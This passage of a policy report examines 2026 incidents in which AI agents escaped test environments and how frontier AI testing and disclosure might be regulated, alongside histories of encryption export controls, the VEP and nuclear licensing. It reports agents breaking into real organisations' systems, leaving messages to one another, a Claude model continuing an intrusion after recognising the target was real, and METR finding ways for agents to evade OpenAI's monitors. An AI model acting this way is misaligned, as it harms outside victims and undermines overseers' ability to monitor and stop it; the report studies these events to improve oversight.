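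| 8 July | Agents began getting out again | None until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The monitoring tools had issued two alerts before the break-in. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the cause but treated agents attacking the company's own network as an acceptable part of a hacking test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

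OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account, which the technical report later provided.

### OpenAI's two pauses

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest training run stayed on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

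OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. This is an improvement, because on 27 June staff could let the test continue even though the alarm was genuine.

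The changes didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which means that most of the delay now comes from deciding to give the order.

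### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Three models behaved differently when they met real systems:

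- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the target was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had considered that this might be the real internet but talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

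Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That is fair for the open connection, but it doesn't excuse what Opus 4.7 did. The Record cautions that Anthropic reconstructed events from transcripts that include the models' own reasoning, which Anthropic's research has found unreliable. The commands in the transcripts are stronger evidence than any account of what Claude believed.

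Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that tests on this scale can expect even very rare failures to happen several times. These failures can also go unnoticed. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic might not have looked for such incidents without OpenAI's announcement, which is a strong argument for requiring companies to report them.

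Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly, and it planned an independent review by METR. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to slow down as OpenAI had. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions a temporary halt in training.

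Google and Meta also disclosed escapes. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands may have occurred over the summer, but nobody has published a count that would confirm this. AISI's incident of 28 July showed that this can happen to government testers too. According to a Constellation Research headline, AISI found 19 attempted attacks.

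### Too late by launch day

The review under Executive Order 14409 starts when a developer hands over a model, usually one that it is about to release. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the NSA would have had no occasion to see it. Even if a developer does plan to release a model, a review in September comes too late to prevent an escape in May.

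Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument in more detail. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, says that examining a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but OpenAI's timeline supports the argument.

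The public version of a model may also be safer than the version still being tested. OpenAI says the protections on its public models would have detected the July activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. If both are right, a tester could have correctly found the public versions well protected without learning anything about the danger in the laboratory.

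Checking Heron's developer would therefore mean looking at the company as well as the model. An examiner would try to reach the internet from a test machine, review past alerts and how staff responded to them, and find out who can stop a run overnight. A review before release is still useful for judging how customers might misuse Heron, but these checks have to start during training.

### The October guidance

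In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued guidance for companies that develop and test frontier models. According to Johnson, it is the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. Most of it applies well before launch.

The agencies recommend technical barriers around the test environment and separate tools to watch for models using access they shouldn't have. They also want testers to search for hidden footholds and for messages that agents leave one another. OpenAI's agents had been leaving such messages since May, and the managers in charge of incident response did not grasp their significance in early July.

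The agencies also say that companies should write shutdown policies in advance and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their advice not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems goes against common practice. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

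Finally, the agencies encourage companies to let independent auditors assess their controls. But the guidance is voluntary, so it gives no agency the right to inspect a test environment, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. Someone harmed by a later escape might cite the guidance in court as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The EU's inquiries into the incidents, by contrast, rest on a law that binds the companies.

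### Assessors inside the company

By then the companies had begun to invite outsiders in. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with staff-like access inside an AI company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic set out its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

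| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six people, with company equipment and workspace | What each agreed assessment needs, such as model versions, source code and monitoring records |
| Length | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
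| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the practical arrangements at Anthropic, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses the lack of a veto. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the terms for the pilots.

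Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, because an assessor with access to one training run can't follow a problem into another project as an employee could. Unlike the other assessors' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

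Apollo's terms allow it to publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the night shift routinely dismisses alerts, and there were no record of it, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

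METR's first results show how redaction works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

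On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, its host, that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An assessor inside the company can evidently contradict it in public, at least on a matter of judgment.

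Inside access has also exposed weaknesses in monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, who found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitors. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. A tester with only a copy of the finished model could not have discovered that gap.

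### How far the bank comparison goes

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury, stations examiners at the largest national banks. The examiners see internal records and talk to staff every day, much as METR's six people can at Anthropic.

The difference is who controls the examiner. The Comptroller's office appoints bank examiners and pays them from fees that national banks must pay by law. A bank can't dismiss an examiner for a harsh finding. The examiners report to the office, which can fine a bank or order it to change its practices.

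Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a statute would.

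METR took no money from Anthropic for the October assessment, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is too big to depend on one client's fees, but it would still have reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic because many of its programmers rely on the tool.

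Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR is better for the public than a bank examiner in one respect, because it publishes its findings while bank examination reports are confidential. But publishing findings can't force a company to fix anything, and even an examiner with legal powers might not use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

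### Public testers, private testers or both

Governments could do all of this work themselves. Placing a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, at each of the five American developers with CAISI agreements would take 30 staff. At an assumed $300,000 a person, they would cost $9 million a year. That is nearly all of CAISI's regular budget of $10 million, but less than a tenth of what Representative Obernolte thinks the centre needs.

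Governments may find it harder to hire testers than to fund them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, about seven times CAISI's regular annual budget, though the money may have to last longer than a year. Private evaluators already have the staff and the companies' cooperation. Permanent government teams would also revive the worries about political favouritism and about spy agencies keeping useful flaws for themselves.

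Relying on private testers alone has its own problems. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and asked why they don't use established security firms. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Small evaluators can also be attacked, and one that works inside several frontier companies would be a valuable target for a serious attacker. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

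Governments should probably do some of the testing themselves and supervise private assessors for the rest. They need their own testers to measure cyber capability against secret intelligence and to set thresholds. Private assessors could do the daily checks inside companies if a public body approved them, paid them from a levy on developers, and had to consent before a company dismissed them. That body would also receive the unredacted report. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from an official with a duty of confidentiality.

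The supervisor would still need enough skill to repeat some of the assessors' tests and make unannounced visits, or it could only check their paperwork. Nuclear regulators keep their own inspectors at reactors, while aviation regulators delegate many checks to manufacturers, so there are precedents for both approaches. Some members of Congress have proposed a federal body to investigate hacks by AI. Inspectors should also visit the government's own laboratories, since AISI's agents attacked real targets a week after OpenAI had publicly warned that this could happen.

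## Encryption and hacking tools: security review under export control

Governments were reviewing software that could serve both attackers and defenders long before anyone tested an AI model. Encryption, the oldest case, scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. This protects a bank's payments but can also hide a foreign army's orders from the NSA.

### Encryption as a munition

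Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to export it needed permission from the State Department, which relied heavily on the NSA's technical advice.

A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key. In 1992 the US government agreed to approve mass-market software for export quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. A 40-bit key could stop a casual eavesdropper but not an intelligence agency. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

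President Clinton transferred export licensing of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996, but the rules remained restrictive at first. The Justice Department gained a say in licensing, and companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

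By then the government was also under pressure from software companies, Congress and the courts. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the limits on posting encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review.

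### Thirty days for a cipher, thirty days for a model

Part of that review survives. Companies now classify most ordinary encryption products themselves, and sometimes send in a yearly report. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment and some tools for breaking into networks, they file a description with BIS and send a copy to the NSA. The description covers the algorithms, key lengths and how the product handles keys. After thirty days, the company can ship to most customers unless BIS has paused the review to ask for more information. Sales to some foreign government customers still require a licence.

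Executive Order 14409 also gives officials 30 days with a covered frontier model, but the two windows work very differently:

| | Sensitive encryption products | Covered frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit | Legal duty before export | None on paper |
| What officials receive | A technical description | Access to the model |
| Criteria | Published regulations | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
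| The NSA's part | Advises; Commerce decides | Its director sets the threshold |
| After 30 days | The company can ship to most customers | Trusted partners get the model, with no time limit on that stage |
| Sales at home | Unaffected | Delayed too |

The encryption review is compulsory, but it is more predictable for companies than the AI scheme. A company can read the rule, work out which category its product falls into and give customers a delivery date. It can ship even if an official doesn't get to its file. A developer in the AI scheme formally has more freedom but can't read the rules, and after Commerce's June letter to Anthropic it may hesitate to use that freedom.

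Governments could copy the encryption review's published categories and its default in favour of release. They could also scale back review as testers become familiar with a type of model, as officials did with common encryption products. If Heron is the fifth model at a level that testers already understand, it may not need as long a wait as the first.

Paperwork like that used in encryption reviews wouldn't be enough to assess an AI model. An expert can learn a lot about an encryption product from its design, but nobody can tell how well Heron can hack from a description of its training. Testers have to run the model, and 30 days is much tighter for that than for reading a form. A developer may also change its model every few weeks, while a company usually needs a new encryption review only if it changes the cryptography.

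The NSA's conflict of interest, on the other hand, is nearly identical. In the 1990s it protected American communications and also wanted foreigners to use ciphers it could break. Moving control of the process to Commerce didn't remove that conflict, but the NSA, which had the strongest interest in weak encryption, no longer worked through a department that usually deferred to it.

### Did the encryption controls work?

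US export controls slowed the routine use of strong encryption. Most people use whatever encryption their software provides, and for years the international versions of American software provided weak keys. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the controls had also reduced Americans' access to strong encryption, because many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of their products.

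The controls did much less to stop someone who wanted strong encryption from getting it. Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later published the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

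In 2015, 15 years after the US government stopped requiring weak export-grade keys, researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted them and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, worked on Americans as well as foreigners.

This record is discouraging for export controls on AI models. The encryption controls worked best on people who accepted the default and worst on determined users, and with hacking models the determined users are the ones who matter. But frontier models are harder to reproduce than ciphers. A few good programmers could write an encryption program from a published paper, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. That gives governments some time, but not much, because open-weight models are about six months behind.

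William Reinsch, who ran Commerce's export controls during the encryption dispute, lists encryption among the technologies where strict American rules encouraged foreign alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he also criticises people who want to export freely, arguing that some of the technology will reach China and Russia whatever the seller promises. He would prefer to "run faster" than competitors. These are his opinions and he gives no figures, but the 1999 count supports his claim about encryption.

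Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see the same thing happening with AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic, and a Japanese company advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, so the order may have helped competitors advertise without creating them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise came before the June order, and low prices could explain much of it. The order more clearly damaged trust, because foreign customers now know that the US government can cut off an American model in an evening.

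### The attempt to control "intrusion software"

Governments also tried to control hacking tools, which are closer to what a dangerous model produces. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, now 42, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies to control, and each country applies the lists through its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

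The definition of intrusion software has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Many exploits alter a program's path in this way, including those used by spies and those researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

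The drafters tried to protect researchers by controlling only the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the problems. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a program that gets past its protections. To help the company repair the router, the researcher explains how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

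BIS published a draft US rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. It would normally have refused licences for tools with built-in exploits for unknown flaws. Because of the deemed-export rule, an engineer might also have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Published information is generally outside export control, so a researcher could have posted an exploit online without a licence but might have needed one to warn the product's manufacturer privately.

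BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. In 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's paper on the Fable jailbreak, was one of the technical experts who helped.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, and cyber incident response covers sharing what responders need during an attack. The members also narrowed the software controls to focus on tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded ordinary updates that a system's owner has authorised.

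The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. By then, American officials had moved from controlling a technique to considering who would receive it and how they would use it. A licence exception allows most exports of these tools, but it is narrower for many government customers and for countries such as China and Russia. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

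### When the model writes the exploit

Heron raises the same problem that arose in 2015. A user gives it a program and asks it to find the flaw, prove that the flaw is real and write a repair. Heron writes an exploit as the proof. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang would make the same request in the same words. Amazon's researchers used the same overlap between repair and attack to get round Fable's safeguards.

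The existing controls probably don't cover Heron as a whole. They apply to software specially designed or modified to generate or control intrusion software, and a general-purpose model fits that description poorly. A version that the company had trained further to write exploits would fit better. But Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview to hack, so a rule based on what a developer designed a model to do could miss the most capable models. Basing the rule on everything a model can do would bring in ordinary programming assistants as well.

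The Wassenaar exemption for reporting flaws is worth copying, but applying it requires knowing who will receive the exploit. A researcher knows whether they are emailing the manufacturer, but Heron can rely only on what the user says. The developer can check who its customers are, unless it has published the weights.

American states are now repeating part of the 2015 mistake. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) finds that none of ten state bills on frontier AI protects researchers who use a model to look for flaws. The bills regulate developers, so they don't make that research illegal. But Michigan's bill requires large developers to plan for a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model". The easiest way to do that is to block anything that looks like an attack, which would also block a good deal of defensive work.

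The controls show little sign of having slowed the spyware trade. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, isn't a Wassenaar member, although its controls draw on Wassenaar's lists. Even in member countries, a licensing requirement only means that the government must approve a sale, and governments often approve sales to friendly governments.

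Controls on particular companies have had clearer effects. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with selling to Turkey without a licence. The case suggests that controls can work against a known seller, but it would have done nothing about a tool that anyone could download.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

Unlike export controls, which govern what companies can send abroad, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs what US agencies do with software flaws they already know about. Most are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, or keep it secret and use it for spying.

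The government created the process in 2010 and revealed it in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. Officials denied knowing about Heartbleed and cited the process as evidence that they favoured disclosure. But Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the charter required (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

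Members include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the Justice Department, which may want to use a flaw, and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and State, which often have more reason to want it repaired. The steps in the original charter are simple:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. A secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how the decision would affect them.
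3. If they can't agree, they vote.
4. If they choose disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If they choose secrecy, they reconsider every year, or at once if they learn that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

A revised charter from 2017 lists what the agencies should weigh. The defensive considerations are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether a fix would reach users. The agencies weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, along with the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret.

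Outsiders can't tell how often the agencies follow that preference. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only official count so far, 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new that year, and the agencies had considered the other ten in earlier years. The agencies don't record how many of the 39 were fixed.

The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that was true of new flaws in 2023, when it disclosed 29, it kept at most three. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to build up the ten older flaws it released. Either it had held some of them for several years or it had been keeping more flaws than it suggested, and the published figures don't show which.

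The count also leaves out flaws that never go through review. Agencies can exempt a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. Congress has put only the reporting duty into law, so a president could change the preference for disclosure without a vote. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

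Secrecy also has a poor record of keeping flaws from others. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, EternalBlue, in April 2017. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March, but many organisations still hadn't installed it in May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

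### Thousands of flaws instead of dozens

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which disclosed 39 flaws in a year, isn't ready for a model that can find thousands. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the VEP must change because AI finds so many flaws. The most practical change would be to disclose flaws automatically and hold a full discussion only when an agency makes a specific case for keeping one secret.

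AI also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND estimated that an outsider would find a given secret flaw with a probability of about 5.7% a year. Over seven years, roughly how long the flaws in its sample survived, that comes to 1 − 0.943^7, or about 34%. If capable models raised the yearly figure to 40%, the risk in the first year alone would exceed the old seven-year risk. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same change from the perspective of intelligence agencies. An agency might respond by disclosing flaws sooner, because a flaw that others will soon find isn't worth much. It might also use its flaws sooner, before they stop working.

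Model testing adds another gap. If NSA testers ask Heron to attack a router and it finds a new flaw, the government has presumably discovered that flaw, and the VEP should apply. But the developer provides Heron under promises of confidentiality, and an agency could argue that these work like a non-disclosure agreement. The White House could close the gap by stating in the testing framework that any flaw found during a review goes through the VEP.

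Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, may receive reports of many flaws that companies find with AI. It collects reports from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but can't order a company to repair anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), officials hadn't said who would run it day to day or how they would protect the data. Both matter because its members include the Defense Department, and a list of serious unrepaired flaws would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

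### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

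Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

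Nobody has said whether the weaknesses went through the VEP. That process was built for flaws that the government finds or buys, but two companies found these and would still know about them whatever officials decided. No single maker could issue a repair, so every bank, website and government office that uses the affected mathematics has to replace it, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it themselves several years from now, but they are now aiming for the first half of 2027.

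Most of the VEP's criteria favour disclosure. The cryptography protects a large part of the internet, and two companies found weaknesses in it within months of each other, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. Other laboratories may well find weaknesses too. Disclosure is also urgent because foreign agencies are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An argument against disclosure is that a method for breaking foreign ciphers would be very valuable to the NSA.

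The government took a middle course that the VEP also allows, telling everyone that a problem existed and how to avoid it but giving details only to a few. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of cryptography that secure most websites. Security managers who followed Prince on social media had more specific advice than those who read only the NSA's notice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects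 his posts with the official texts.

There is a good case for withholding the method, and some case for withholding the algorithm's name, because the name would show rival laboratories where to point their own models. But the name would also help defenders, such as a hospital that needs five years to replace all its encryption and has to decide what to replace first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, and the lack of detail about the later discovery led to rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster.

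The NSA's conduct is reassuring in one respect, because it told people to stop using cryptography it might have been able to exploit. Outsiders can't tell how quickly it did so, because the companies won't say when they made their discoveries. A two-week delay would have been reasonable preparation, but a six-month delay would look more like the agency was using what it had learned.

The NSA has kept a cryptographic method secret with a company's help before. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they built the US government's Data Encryption Standard to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method to itself. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM's silence protected a valuable secret for about 16 years, but it also left users of other ciphers with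 no way to know they were vulnerable to the attack.

Sixteen years of secrecy is unlikely this time, because at least two companies have models that can find such weaknesses. Some people have called for limits on cryptographic research by American AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI object that laboratories in other countries would make the same discoveries. The history of encryption controls suggests they are right, since a researcher in France broke Netscape's export-grade key. The companies have a commercial interest in that argument, but it doesn't require them to keep the details secret indefinitely. Under the VEP, agencies have to reconsider a secret flaw every year. Officials could set a similar review date here, perhaps in mid-2027, when both companies expect to have replaced their own encryption. They would then either name the algorithms or explain why they still can't.

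## Reactors, pathogens and aircraft: permits, inspectors and delegated checks

Export controls apply when a technology is about to reach someone abroad. For nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens and airliners, American law requires permission much earlier, before anyone runs the reactor, stores the pathogen or flies paying passengers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the health and agriculture departments jointly run the programme that regulates pathogens, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

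| Task | Reactors | Dangerous pathogens | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the danger | The company, with NRC review | Government scientists | The manufacturer, with review by the FAA or its delegates |
| Setting the threshold | NRC, in published rules | The two departments, in a published list | FAA, in published standards |
| Checking safeguards and security | NRC inspectors, some of them at the plant every day | Inspectors from both departments; the FBI checks people | FAA and the manufacturer's own authorised staff |
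| Deciding | NRC | The two departments | FAA |
| Enforcing decisions and hearing appeals | NRC, then the federal courts | The two departments, then the federal courts | FAA, then the National Transportation Safety Board or the courts |

For reactors and airliners, the company does most of the measuring, while the government sets the threshold and decides whether to approve them. The roles are nearly reversed for frontier models, which Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test, leaving the decision to the company. A government can rely on a company's measurements if it has the skill to check them and the power to refuse a permit.

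### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

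In 1970, an AEC engineer who doubted that a reactor's emergency cooling would work could, by saying so, have delayed a dozen plants that the AEC itself had been urging utilities to build. The engineer might have spoken up anyway, and the AEC might have dealt with the doubt honestly, but the public would have had no way to know whether either had happened.

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its development. Supporters presumably agreed because an industry also suffers when nobody trusts its regulator. President Ford signed the law that October, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and a separate research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The NRC was designed as an independent commission with five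 members, according to a memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Congress left all five tasks with the NRC, so the split separated conflicting interests rather than tasks. CAISI and the NSA each have a similar conflict of interest. Moving decisions from the NSA to a civilian agency would solve only half the problem if that agency were in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

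### Licences, fees and resident inspectors

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a detailed safety analysis. NRC staff question it, often for years, and an independent committee of experts advises on the hazards. Opponents, such as people who live near the site, can ask for a hearing. No AI regime gives outsiders a comparable right to challenge a release.

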